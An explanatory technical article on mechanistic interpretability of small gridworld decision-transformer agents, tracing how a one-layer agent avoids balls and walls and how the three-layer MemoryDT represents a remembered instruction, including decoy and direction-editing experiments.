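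These numbers are arbitrary labels, but a linear input layer treats them as amounts. If $w$ is the learned weight on the object code of the square ahead, a ball there adds $6w$ and the goal adds $8w$, so the ball's contribution is always three quarters of the goal's. The layer cannot give the two contributions opposite signs using the object code alone, and must also use the colour code to do this.

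Joseph Bloom had left the integers in for simplicity and noticed the problem only well into the analysis. Early versions of the agent learned to avoid the balls and then avoided the goal too. Bloom fixed this by training more often on the last step of each episode, where a successful agent enters the goal. The example training command in the documentation for Bloom's toolkit uses a value of 0.1 for this setting.

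The alternative is a one-hot code, which replaces each integer with a row of zeros containing a single one. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes a converter that uses 20 entries per square, with 11 for objects, 6 for colours and 3 for door states. A grey wall, which is (2, 5, 0) in integers, becomes 17 zeros and three ones. The full observation has $7 \times 7 \times 20 = 980$ entries, of which 147 are ones.

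MemoryDT uses this code. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, write its observation token as a sum,

$$o_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

where $I_t(i,j,c)$ is 1 if item $c$ is at position $(i,j)$ and 0 otherwise, and $f_{i,j,c}$ is a learned vector for that item in that place. An analyst can look up the vector for "key, two squares to the left" and examine it directly. Bloom and Bailey also chose a sum because it makes whole observations harder to memorise. The price is that the network starts with no notion of space or of sameness. A key on one square and a key on the next are unrelated facts until training relates them.

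The bad encoding may have distorted the first project less than one would fear. In a later comment, Bloom reported repeating the work with a better encoding and getting mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

### Reading a calibration curve

Before looking inside an agent, an analyst needs to know that its behaviour changes with the request. The documentation page *src.decision_transformer package* gives the default settings in Bloom's code: 21 requests from −1 to 1, 100 episodes for each, and a 95% interval around the average. When plotted, the results of a perfectly calibrated agent lie on the diagonal, and those of an agent that ignores the request form a flat line. Steps in the plot suggest that the agent switches between a few distinct behaviours.

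Average return can be misleading. An agent that hits a ball in half its episodes and succeeds with a return of 0.9 in the other half averages −0.05, almost the same as one that always waits for the time limit. Because its outcomes vary so much, its average over 100 episodes is also uncertain by about 0.19 in either direction.

Bloom's first agent was accurate when asked for returns of −1, 0 and about 1, but the curve of achieved against requested return was S-shaped between those points. Bloom judged this good enough for analysis. At −1 the agent failed fairly reliably, at 0 it usually survived until time ran out, and near 1 it usually reached the goal. No recorded episode ended with a return between −1 and 0, so the agent had no right answer to learn for requests in that range.

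The error for requested returns between 0 and 1 is harder to excuse. Under the reward formula, a return of 0.8 means reaching the goal after 22% of the allowed steps, and 0.3 means reaching it after 78%. To earn a requested return of 0.3, an agent has to dodge balls for most of the episode before going to the goal. Bloom's agent reached the goal far too early and earned closer to 0.8.

Bloom had partly blamed the randomly moving balls for the agent's timing errors. The commenter who thought that the balls' delays could average out gave the example of an agent that might not arrive on step 14 but could arrive between steps 10 and 18. Bloom agreed that this could work with unlimited data, and added another reason for the errors. Arriving at the wrong time probably adds very little to the training loss compared with failing when the return indicates success, so little of the network's capacity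 may be used for timing.

The direction of the error also supports the commenter. Balls that get in the way delay an agent and lower its return, but this agent's return was too high. The shortage of slow successes in the recordings, perhaps together with the weak training signal, explains the high return much better.

MemoryDT had the same weakness. It distinguished success from failure but had not learned how the return relates to the time taken. Both agents are therefore suitable for studying how a model switches between succeeding and failing on request, but poorly suited to studying how it represents an amount of reward.

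### Why the board should vary

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an actor-critic network that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They found interpretable features mainly in one layer, where the features located objects such as coins and enemies. The arrangement of objects was also what the game randomised. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data varies enough at that level.

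The "only if" half rests on the idea that training does not push a network to learn general features when memorising is enough. They intend the "if" half more loosely, because a feature must also be useful for the task. To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers scored the interpretability of eight features from each network. The table shows their published figures, averaged over two networks and both scorers.

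| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features scored as interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The trend is large, but the scoring was rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The scorers could also partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

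They also describe a more specific problem with cues that always appear together. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the network's estimate of success should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for each cue, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimate is the same either way, but in the second case an analyst would conclude that the network treats long walls as a bad sign.

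This problem is worse in Dynamic Obstacles, because in Bloom's version the goal is always green and in the same corner. The agent can recognise it by its object code, its colour code or the walls that meet beside it, and nothing in training favours one cue over the others. A component that responds when the goal is ahead might be detecting a corner instead. Partly for this reason, Bloom remained unsure about some details of the agent and planned tasks in which the goal moves and the colours change.

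If an agent is already trained, an analyst can separate the cues by editing its observation, for instance by placing a goal in the middle of the board. But the agent never saw such a board in training, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Varying the boards used in training avoids this problem.

MemoryDT's task varies even less between episodes, with only four layouts. Bloom and Bailey still expected it to encourage abstraction, because the agent sees the same object at different places in its view as it moves and turns. The network's long context is also useful in this task, since an agent on the best route sees its instruction only at the start.

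### Software

Bloom's toolkit has scripts for training a PPO agent, recording its episodes and training a decision transformer on them. It builds on TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing a transformer's internal activations. It includes an app in which the researcher plays the gridworld by keyboard while watching the model's action preferences and activations. The researcher can easily take the agent off its usual route this way, though Bloom warns that such informal exploration could miss counterexamples. The documentation specifies Minigrid 2.1.0 and an early branch of TransformerLens, so anyone reviving the code will probably need to update it.

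*DT-Circuits* (sadhumitha-s, 2026) is a newer toolkit, also built on TransformerLens, specifically for decision transformers. Its stated aims are to measure how the observation, action and return tokens each contribute to the action logits, and to find by intervention the smallest set of components that a behaviour needs. It also covers sparse features and comes with a browser demo, DT-Explorer.

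General tools need more preparation. EnvPool can run many copies of an environment at once to collect episodes, but it supplies Minigrid observations in the standard integer code, which the user still has to convert. The package behind *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* draws a graph of how features affect one another and the output, but it requires transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's MLP blocks. To use this method on a gridworld agent, a researcher would first have to train transcoders for the agent and adapt the package to its observation, action and return tokens.

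## Tracing one decision through a one-layer agent

The Dynamic Obstacles agent gives the forward action a probability close to zero when a ball is on the square ahead and the requested return is 0.90. Joseph Bloom traced that decision through the network in February 2023, and gave a rougher account of how the same agent treats walls and the goal. The network has embeddings (input vectors) for the observation, the requested return and the timestep, followed by two attention heads (head 0 and head 1) and one MLP block. The requested return can affect the action only through the attention heads.

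### Three requests, three behaviours

Bloom first described the agent's behavior, noting what it avoided walking into at three requested returns. The highest requested return was 0.90 because no episode can earn 1.

| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids balls | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | Yes | Yes | No |

Lowering the requested return from 0.90 to −1 makes the agent more likely to walk into balls and less likely to enter the goal. A commenter asked whether the agent at −1 was roughly the agent at 1 with a constant pull to the left. Bloom answered that the two behave in qualitatively different ways. The table supports this, since a constant pull to the left would make the agent less likely to walk into either object. Bloom describes what the network learned as a set of three-part rules, in which a return and a fact about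 the observation together lead to an action.

Hitting a wall also ends the episode with a return of −1, so an agent given a request for −1 could walk into the nearest wall, but it appears not to. The "yes" at 0 in the column for balls doesn't fit Bloom's statement elsewhere in the same analysis that the agent avoids balls at requests above roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Perhaps the avoidance strengthens gradually as the request rises.

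### One number for each component

Of the agent's three actions, forward, left and right, Bloom mostly compared forward with right. Along that preference direction, the forward logit minus the right logit, $\Delta$, splits into five numbers (leaving aside constant bias terms):

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{observation}} + \Delta_{\text{time}} + \Delta_{\text{head 0}} + \Delta_{\text{head 1}} + \Delta_{\text{MLP}}$$

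Each number is the dot product of one added vector with $w_{\text{forward}} - w_{\text{right}}$, so a positive number favours forward and a negative one favours right. The requested return has no number of its own because its embedding is at a different position, but its effect is included in the numbers for the heads and the MLP.

Bloom calls this a one-step version of integrated gradients, an attribution method that Hilton and colleagues described in their CoinRun study. Integrated gradients moves an activation from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in the output. In this agent, the logits are a linear function of the final stream, so one step gives the same result as many.

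Comparing forward with right leaves out the third action, left. Bloom justifies this by arguing that the left and right logits rise and fall together, so whatever favours forward over right usually favours it over left too. But a component that makes the agent turn left instead of right could contribute almost nothing along the forward-minus-right direction. The agent's habit of going round the board clockwise is partly a preference between the two turns, so studying it would also require the right-minus-left direction.

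### Removing one component at a time

Bloom then ablated head 0, head 1 and the MLP in turn, replacing each one's output with its average. Replacing it with zero gave similar results. These are the published examples:

| Component removed | What is ahead | Requested return | Probability of forward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | The goal, approached from above | −1 | About 0 | 0.48 |
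| Head 1 | A ball | 0.90 | About 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | The goal, approached from the left | −1 | About 0 | 0.88 |

(A caption in the original calls the object in the third example an obstacle. The surrounding text calls it the goal, which must be right, because the agent doesn't avoid balls at −1.)

In the first example, right ended up with a probability of 0.24 and left with 0.28. The preference for forward is therefore $\ln(0.48/0.24) \approx 0.69$ over right and $\ln(0.48/0.28) \approx 0.54$ over left, and in this case both comparisons lead to the same conclusion. An agent that always takes its most probable action would now enter the goal, while one that samples from its probabilities would do so about half the time. Removing head 1 had a larger effect. It left forward at 0.90, so the preference over right is at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, however the remaining 0.10 is split between the two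 turns.

Both heads seem only to oppose forward moves. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal at requests of −1 and 0, but does not push it in at 0.90. Head 1 keeps the agent away from balls at requests of 0 and above, but does not push it into them at −1. The push forward comes largely from the observation's own vector, which usually favours moving ahead unless a wall is in the way. So the agent goes forward by default, and the request affects which objects stop it.

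The goal needs two entries in the table because the agent treats it differently depending on the direction of approach. The goal must be in the bottom right corner, since the agent can enter it from above and from the left. The observation is always oriented so that the agent faces up, which puts the side wall on its left when it comes from above and the bottom wall on its right when it comes from the left. The agent has to learn to connect these two patterns during training, and it apparently did not do so fully. A clockwise route reaches the corner from above, so the recordings probably contain more arrivals from that side. That may be why a head handles one approach and the MLP the other, though Bloom offers no explanation.

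Following the walls clockwise did not separate this way, since it depended on both heads and the MLP. Each row of the table is based on one example board. Bloom also explored other situations by playing the game, but did not publish how often each ablation changes the action across many boards. The ablations therefore show that a component can be necessary for a behaviour, but not whether it always is.

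### What the observation contributes before the return arrives

The observation's own term, $\Delta_{\text{observation}}$, comes from a single linear layer, so an analyst can read parts of it directly from the weights. For the square ahead of the agent, Bloom found a weight of 0.27 on the object code and −0.742 on the colour code:

$$\text{contribution} = 0.27 \times \text{object code} - 0.742 \times \text{colour code}$$

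| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Ball | 6 | 2 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

Compared with an empty square, a wall lowers the odds of forward over right by a factor of about 31, because $e^{3.17+0.27} \approx 31$. The goal raises those odds by a factor of about 3, and a ball hardly changes them. This part of the network therefore works mainly as a wall detector and only weakly as a goal detector.

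These contributions are the same at every request, because no head has yet brought in the return. That helps explain why the agent avoids walls even at −1, when hitting one would satisfy the request. To make it hit a wall, the heads and the MLP would have to overcome a contribution of −3.17. Under the earlier split between habit and evidence, wall avoidance looks like habit. Asked how the observation could favour an action before the network had used the return, Bloom replied that some of the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the return. In one example with a wall to the agent's left, the observation alone strongly favoured forward over right.

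The integer codes also limit what these weights can express. With only two weights for the square, the ball's contribution is tied to the other two:

$$\text{ball} \approx 0.26 \times \text{wall} + 0.68 \times \text{goal}$$

This holds for any weights. If the goal contributes +1.42, the ball can contribute a negative amount only if the wall contributes less than about −3.7. For this square, the layer can't encourage the goal and strongly discourage balls without discouraging walls far more. Bloom attributes the agent's much stronger avoidance of walls than of balls to the encoding. The encoding also means that most ball avoidance has to happen elsewhere.

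The table covers one of the 49 squares in view. Each square's door code is always zero on this board, and weight decay shrank its weights to around $10^{-38}$. That leaves 98 numbers, two per square, that can affect the decision, and many of the weights outside the table are large enough to do so. When Bloom plotted the weights as a map of the view, the pattern looked noisy. The timestep embedding also has a small effect. Its contribution to the forward action trends slightly upward, but Bloom could not tell whether the trend meant anything.

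### How head 1 stops the agent in front of a ball

The requested return enters as one learned vector multiplied by the requested number. The dot product of that vector with the forward-over-right direction is about 1.13. At a request of 0.90, the embedding therefore points towards forward by about 1.02. (Its dot product with the right-over-left direction is only −0.16, so it hardly distinguishes between the turns.)

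Head 1 divides its attention between the return and the observation, with attention weights that sum to one. Its QK circuit computes the return's score partly from what is on the square ahead. Bloom reports that this circuit has weights of −0.244 on the object code and −0.217 on the colour code, so almost any object there shifts attention from the return to the observation.

The OV circuit then determines what the head writes when it reads the observation. Its weights on the forward logit are −0.864 for the object code and +0.168 for the colour code. Multiplying both pairs of weights by the codes gives the following figures for the square ahead:

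| Square ahead | QK: contribution to the return's attention score | OV: contribution to the forward logit at full attention on the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Ball | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

A ball therefore shifts the head's attention from an input that favours moving forward to one that opposes it, and also makes the opposition stronger. A wall shifts attention too, but the head writes almost the same thing for a wall as for an empty square, which fits with the observation's own vector being the wall detector.

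An example shows how the two circuits combine. Suppose the head splits its attention evenly when the square ahead is empty, and suppose it passes on the return's push unchanged. Both are assumptions. The rest follows from the published weights, at a request of 0.90:

| Square ahead | Attention on the observation | From the observation | From the return | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | −0.43 | +0.51 | +0.08 |
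| Ball | 82% | −3.96 | +0.19 | −3.77 |

In this example, the head's output goes from nearly neutral to strongly against moving forward. About half of the change comes from the shift in attention, since with attention fixed at 50%, the total in front of a ball would be −1.92. The MLP then tends to add to the heads' output, and together they outweigh the push forward from the observation's own vector.

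Attention's share of the effect depends on whether Bloom's QK weights are the values before or after scaling, which is unclear from the published weights. Transformers normally divide attention scores by the square root of the head's width before the softmax. If two heads share 128 dimensions equally, each has a width of 64, so the divisor is 8. If the QK weights are the values before that division, attention on the observation rises only from 50% to 55%, and the head's total in front of a ball is −2.19. Nearly all of the effect would then come from the OV circuit. A researcher could measure attention's share by placing a ball ahead while holding head 1's attention at its value for an empty square.

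### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The circuit also has to depend on the request, since the agent avoids balls at 0.90 but not at −1. Bloom starts from this requirement but doesn't say how the request changes the QK circuit. The architecture suggests that the request multiplies the QK weights above, if those weights apply to the return's learned vector. A ball ahead would then change the return's score by −1.7 at a request of 0.90, by nothing at 0, and by +1.9 at −1. At −1, the ball would draw attention towards the return, so the head would suppress moving forward less. This fits the behaviour and would make ball avoidance increase with the request. However, it is an inference from the weights, because Bloom doesn't report the head's attention at −1.

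The return's push towards forward is less certain. The figure of 1.13 is for the embedding before a head has processed it, but the OV circuit transforms the embedding before it reaches the observation's position, which could shrink the push or reverse it. Bloom notes that the return would favour forward if a head moved it across, but gives no figure for the transformed vector. The sign is also a problem, because a requested return of −1 multiplies the vector by −1 and points it away from forward. That would help the agent stay out of the goal but would also discourage it from hitting a ball.

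The agent's behaviour at the goal is harder to explain. At 0.90 it enters the goal and avoids balls, yet on these weights it should be slightly less likely to enter the goal than to hit a ball. Through head 1, a goal on the square ahead lowers the forward logit by up to 6.74, compared with 4.85 for a ball, because the goal has a higher object code. The observation's own vector favours the goal over the ball by only 1.28, too little to offset the difference of 1.89. This comparison is rough, because the head's figures are for the forward logit alone and the observation's are for forward over right.

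Something else must reverse that order. It could be the MLP, or the weights on the squares containing the two walls that meet at the goal's corner, since those walls are always in view when the agent is about to enter. The published circuit explains well why removing head 1 makes the agent hit balls, but it only partly explains how the agent distinguishes a ball from the goal. It also does not show how the extra training on final steps stopped the agent from avoiding the goal.

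### A non-linear MLP

Bloom writes that the agent's preferences can be split into contributions because it has no layer normalisation or non-linearities. But the agent has an MLP, which would normally apply a non-linear activation function between its two layers of weights. Without that function, the two layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication.

The code documentation makes a linear MLP unlikely. Joseph Bloom's toolkit, which builds on TransformerLens, includes an example command for training a Dynamic Obstacles agent of this size, and the command gives the agent an MLP with 256 hidden neurons. According to TransformerLens' *HookedTransformerConfig*, the user must choose an activation function unless the model has only attention layers, and every option listed is non-linear, though the page describes a later version than the one Bloom used. The MLP in the ordinary decision transformer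 is also non-linear, with ReLU as the default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Bloom's write-up specifically mentions removing only the tanh functions on the inputs and layer normalisation. Bloom most likely used "non-linearities" to mean those tanh functions and kept the MLP's activation function, though the documentation doesn't identify it.

$\Delta$ still splits into five numbers, because the split needs only the last step to be linear. Tracing the MLP's number back to the heads is harder. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* (2023), a tutorial on small transformers, shows that an activation function breaks the path from a head to the logits into two linear pieces. One runs from the input through the head to the MLP's hidden neurons, and the other runs from those neurons to the logits. The QK circuit is unchanged because it acts before the MLP.

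Bloom's OV weights describe the direct path from head 1 to the forward logit and leave out the path through the MLP. With ReLU, for instance, a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A head that adds 1 therefore has no effect on a neuron that the observation puts at −2, but raises the output of one at +2 by 1. So the finding that the MLP amplifies the heads may hold in the situations Bloom examined and fail in others. Callum McDougall, who ran the training programme where the project began, suggested comparing what the neurons respond to with what head 1 writes. Bloom planned to do this, which would have begun to show how head 1 affects the forward logit through the MLP.

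Attention is non-linear too. The return's score depends on a product of the return and the observation, and the softmax then turns the scores into weights. Multiplying the two inputs is useful because it lets the same requested return have different effects depending on the object in front of the agent. But a single picture of the QK weights therefore cannot show the attention in every situation, and one square's contribution depends on how the rest of the view affects the scores.

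### How far the clean division might extend

Bloom called the analysis a "proof of concept (and practice!)" and did not regard it as rigorous evidence. It used no activation patching, which Bloom thought might have been excessive for such a small model. Bloom also tuned the training settings for interpretability, so the clean division of labour may reflect those settings as much as decision transformers in general.

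The division also surprised one commenter, who already expected different situations to activate different behaviours in trained agents, but not that single components would account for them so clearly. Bloom had not expected this either, and suggested measuring how localised each behaviour was with something like excluded loss, which tracks how much worse a model predicts after an analyst removes a proposed mechanism. Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same separation in larger models, but said it would be worth explaining precisely if it appeared in a bigger agent with a harder task and a longer context.

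## Tracing a remembered instruction through a three-layer agent

MemoryDT is a three-layer agent that Joseph Bloom presented in May 2023. It has over a million parameters, and it can't solve its task from the current observation alone. Bloom and Jay Bailey later located the part of its input that represents one remembered fact, and showed that reversing that fact usually reversed the agent's choice. They did not find the circuit that turns the fact into an action.

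### A task that needs two facts

In Minigrid's Memory task, the agent starts in a small room with a key or a ball on its left. It walks down a narrow corridor to a split, with a key at one end and a ball at the other, and has to go to the object that matches the one in the starting room. Farama Foundation's *Memory*, the task's documentation page, gives the same reward formula for success as in Dynamic Obstacles, and a reward of 0 for reaching the wrong object or running out of time. The quickest success takes six steps (four forward, one turn, and one more forward). With a limit of 50 steps, that would return $1 - 0.9 \times 6/50 = 0.892$, which matches the highest possible return Bloom and Bailey give.

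They call the object in the starting room the instruction and the two objects at the split the targets. Nothing else varies between episodes, so there are only four cases:

| Instruction | Target on the left | Target on the right | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left |

The correct turn is the exclusive-or of two facts. Let $A$ be 1 if the instruction is a key and $B$ be 1 if the ball is on the left. The agent should turn left when exactly one of them is 1, and right otherwise. Neither the instruction nor the layout of the targets alone gives any clue about which way to turn.

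A weighted sum of the two facts can't determine the turn either. Suppose the network scored a left turn as $aA + bB + c$. The scores for the two left-turn cases add up to $a + b + 2c$, and so do the scores for the two right-turn cases, so the score can't be positive in the left-turn cases and negative in the right-turn cases. From the starting square the agent can see the instruction and both targets, but its observation token is a sum of learned vectors. No single direction in that token therefore encodes the correct turn, and a non-linear part of the network has to combine the facts.

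### One decision and one exception

When Bloom asked MemoryDT for a return of about 0.90, it followed a fixed routine with high confidence. It walked to the end of the corridor, turned towards the matching object and stepped forward. When asked for a return of 0, it turned the other way and walked to the wrong object.

The correct turn therefore depends on an exclusive-or of three facts, the instruction, the layout and the request, since lowering the request reverses the turn. Changing the instruction from a ball to a key pushes the agent left in one layout and right in the other, so the two effects cancel when averaged across layouts. An analyst comparing instructions has to keep the layout and the request fixed.

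The turn at the end of the corridor is the only real decision in the episode. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom reports that once the agent has turned, it goes forward even if it had preferred the opposite turn one step earlier.

The one exception occurs when the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the request is about 0.90. The model does not strongly favour either turn. An agent that always takes its most probable action turns right twice, which points it back down the corridor towards the instruction. A third right turn leaves it facing the key, and it goes on to collect the reward. Bloom calls this the "look back". It takes two more steps than a single left turn, which would lower the return by only 0.036 under a 50-step limit.

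The agent hesitates even though the network can distinguish the losing turn from the winning one. In the same layout with a request of 0, it turned right, towards the ball, 88% of the time. Bloom left this contradiction unexplained. MemoryDT may have copied the look back from the PPO agent in its recordings. That agent had learned to take slightly wasteful actions to earn a bonus for unpredictability. Bloom hoped to compare the two agents' action preferences, which would test this explanation.

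### Finding a direction for the instruction

MemoryDT learns a separate vector for each kind of object on each square of its view, and the instruction appears on different squares as the agent moves. Bloom and Bailey number the squares by column and row, with the agent always at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row. At the start the instruction is at (2,6), directly to the agent's left. After the agent walks down the corridor and turns round, the same object is at (4,2), four rows ahead and one column to the right. If the agent turns early, the object appears at (1,5) or (0,5). The network has to learn from the recordings that the object means the same thing in all these positions.

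Bloom and Bailey checked whether it had by comparing the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They sorted the vectors to put similar ones next to each other. Many vectors resembled no others and had hardly grown during training. The longest vectors belonged mostly to keys, balls and the colour green.

The key and ball vectors formed three groups by role: one for squares where the agent sees the instruction, one for squares where it sees the targets from the start of the corridor, and one for squares where it sees the targets from the end. Within these groups, a key and a ball on the same square tended to have opposite vectors. Objects that often appear together, such as a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2), had similar vectors.

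Bloom and Bailey then applied principal component analysis to the instruction group. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. They used the keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3), and the first two components explained 85.12% of the variance. The first component separated keys from balls at all four positions, which made it a candidate for a direction meaning "the instruction is a key" at one end and "the instruction is a ball" at the other. (They credit this component alone with 60% of the variance, but for a group of six vectors, whereas their list gives eight.)

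The same direction appeared to varying degrees in the vectors for many other squares where the instruction might be visible, usually with similar strength and opposite signs for keys and balls. This is good evidence that the network learned something more general than a fact about one square.

The second component was harder to interpret. It partly distinguished sightings at the start from sightings during the look back, but its sign depended on whether the object was a key or a ball. It also responded to objects at (3,4), which this interpretation doesn't predict. Bloom and Bailey suspect the method is at fault, because it finds only perpendicular directions and the network's features need not be perpendicular.

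For the targets, two components explained 83.69% of the variance. One represented the layout as seen from the start of the corridor, and the other as seen from the end. So the network used two separate directions for the target layout, though it had a single shared direction for the instruction. Bloom and Bailey saw a very faint sign of a more general target feature and thought that longer training might bring it out. They tested only the instruction direction by intervention, so their account of the targets only describes the geometry.

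### Why the vectors share directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition. Features that rarely occur together can share dimensions with little loss in performance, but they interfere with each other when they do occur together. Unrelated features spread as far apart as they can in isotropic superposition, the simplest form, while related features that call for similar outputs cluster together in anisotropic superposition.

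Bloom and Bailey saw both patterns in MemoryDT. The target vectors formed two nearly perpendicular pairs of opposites, close to the isotropic pattern, while the instruction vectors clustered. Using opposite vectors for a key and a ball on the same square requires only one direction, which works because the two objects can never be there together.

It is less clear that a shortage of space caused any of this. The network has 980 input vectors in 256 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, but most stand for things the agent rarely or never sees in a task with four layouts. In a later progress update on the research-funding site Manifund, Bloom wrote that the model had extensive superposition despite plenty of capacity, and that earlier intuitions about it had been somewhat flawed.

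The instruction also has a simpler description. A key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) have the same consequence for the turn, so their shared direction may be more a way to represent one feature that several squares can reveal than a way to fit many features into a small space. Bloom and Bailey mention this interpretation too, and say they are less sure about the link to superposition than about their basic results. The causal tests don't depend on which description is right.

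### Fooling the agent with decoys

If the network identifies the instruction by adding up contributions along one direction, other objects should be able to override the real instruction. Suppose a key at (2,6) contributes +1. A ball elsewhere that contributes −1 would cancel it, and two of these balls would bring the total to −1, the same as if the instruction had been a ball.

Bloom and Bailey tested this prediction on episodes in which the agent had walked forward four times and had to choose a turn. They changed only the first observation, in one of four ways: they swapped the instruction for the opposite object, added one decoy of the opposite kind at (0,5), added one at (4,2), or added both decoys. In the decoy conditions the real instruction stayed in place, and the agent's later observations didn't change. (The list of edits puts the second decoy at (2,4), but the rest of the write-up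 has (4,2). The latter must be right, since (4,2) is in the instruction group and (2,4) is not.)

They measured the result as a restored logit difference, which here means the share of a real swap's effect on the left-minus-right logit difference that the decoys reproduce. A score of 1 would mean the decoys reproduced the full effect.

Bloom and Bailey ran the test for all four layouts at requests of 0.892 and 0, eight combinations in all. Two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the best score was 0.92. That is a strong result for a prediction that came from the geometry of the input vectors and concerned a first observation that never occurred in training.

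Single decoys were less predictable. On the simple account, each should score about 0.5. This was roughly true in about half the cases, but in others a single decoy had almost no effect. The score also depended on which of the two positions the decoy was in. With a ball as the instruction, the ball on the left and a request of 0, a key at (0,5) scored 0.43 and a key at (4,2) scored 0.03.

Bloom and Bailey measured the edited observations along the instruction direction and found that two decoys moved them less than a real swap did, which explains part of the shortfall. If each decoy contributed −0.9 instead of −1, for example, the total would be −0.8, and a network that responded linearly would score 0.9.

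The uneven effects of the single decoys may come from a non-linear response. A single decoy nearly cancels the instruction, leaving the total close to zero. If the turn depends steeply on the total around that point, a slightly stronger decoy can have a much larger effect. Bloom and Bailey saw an S-shaped response in some combinations and a nearly straight one in others, and took this as a hint that the network uses different mechanisms in different situations. One S-shaped response came from the same instruction and layout as the uneven pair, but at the high request.

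### Editing the direction itself

A decoy's vector also has components in directions other than the instruction direction, and the decoys might have worked through one of those. Bloom and Bailey therefore also edited the observation along the instruction direction alone and plotted the logit difference against the value they set.

The curves closely resembled those from the decoys and were clearer. From this they concluded that the instruction direction entirely explains the decoys' effect. The evidence supports most of that, but "entirely" is a little strong because they judged the match by comparing plots. They also didn't test a decoy on a square where the direction is nearly absent. If such a decoy had left the turn unchanged, it would have ruled out the possibility that any extra key or ball confuses the agent.

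Bloom and Bailey also tried the decoys on a second model, MemoryDT-GatedMLP, trained on the same data with a different kind of MLP block. Two decoys came closer to the effect of a real swap than they had in MemoryDT, and sometimes exceeded it. The second model also had the same imbalance between the single decoys at (0,5) and (4,2). The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, but Bloom and Bailey point out that the two models are similar enough that the transfer isn't surprising.

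Bloom and Bailey treat MemoryDT as weak evidence that interpretability and robustness, meaning how well a network resists inputs designed to fool it, don't always rise together. It seems to be a counterexample to some researchers' claim that more interpretable networks are more robust. MemoryDT adds up evidence from several squares, which is easy for an analyst to understand and works well in ordinary episodes, where there is only ever one instruction. But an attacker can exploit this simple method by adding decoys. To resist them, the network would need more complicated machinery, which would probably be harder to interpret.

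### A layout where the turn does not reverse

Reversing the instruction direction often reversed the agent's turn, but not in the layout that Bloom and Bailey label "Key-Ball" when the request was 0.892. They concluded that MemoryDT doesn't quite implement the exclusive-or, and left the explanation to future work.

The look back is a likely explanation, though Bloom and Bailey don't make the connection. If their label gives the left target first, this layout has the key on the left and the ball on the right. When the instruction is a ball, the agent should turn right to reach it. When the instruction is a key, the agent should turn left, but in this case it tends to look back, which also begins with a right turn. Reversing the instruction would then change the agent's plan without changing its first action.

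Logits from Bloom's earlier patching experiment fit this account. When the instruction was a key, the left-minus-right logit difference in this layout was −0.066, so the agent was almost evenly split between the two turns. Changing the instruction to a ball moved the difference to −8.275, a very strong preference for turning right. The instruction had a large effect, but neither value favoured turning left.

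Bloom's text assigns these figures to a request of 0, but it has probably swapped the labels for the two requests. With a key as the instruction in this layout, the agent turned right 88% of the time at a request of 0, which is far from an even split, and Bloom describes it as unsure at about 0.90. The figure given for the other request, −5.096, fits the 88% well. It makes a right turn about 160 times as likely as a left one, so most of the remaining 12% would be the useless actions that the agent takes more often at low requests.

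This case also exposes a weakness in the restored logit difference. A decoy that scored 0.9 here would move the difference from −0.066 to about −7.5. The score would look excellent even though the agent never favored turning left. A better test would let the edited agent keep acting and record which object it reaches.

### Patching the instruction and the return

The decoys and the direct edits act on the first observation's vector before any layer has processed it. They show what information matters but not where it goes. Bloom had used activation patching to trace its path.

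MemoryDT's context has room for nine observations and fills from the right. After four steps, the starting observation is in the fifth slot, and the observation the agent uses to choose its turn is in the ninth. When Bloom switched the instruction between a key and a ball, the information moved immediately from the fifth slot to the ninth, without collecting in the slots between. In at least one first-layer head, the observation positions attended to the starting observation, which fits this movement.

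If "immediately" means through the attention heads of the first layer, the transfer happens before any MLP block has processed the starting observation. For a given attention pattern, the heads then move a linear function of that observation. A linear function can't compute the exclusive-or, so the network probably carries the instruction forward and combines it with the layout at the end of the corridor, where both targets are in view again, though Bloom didn't test this.

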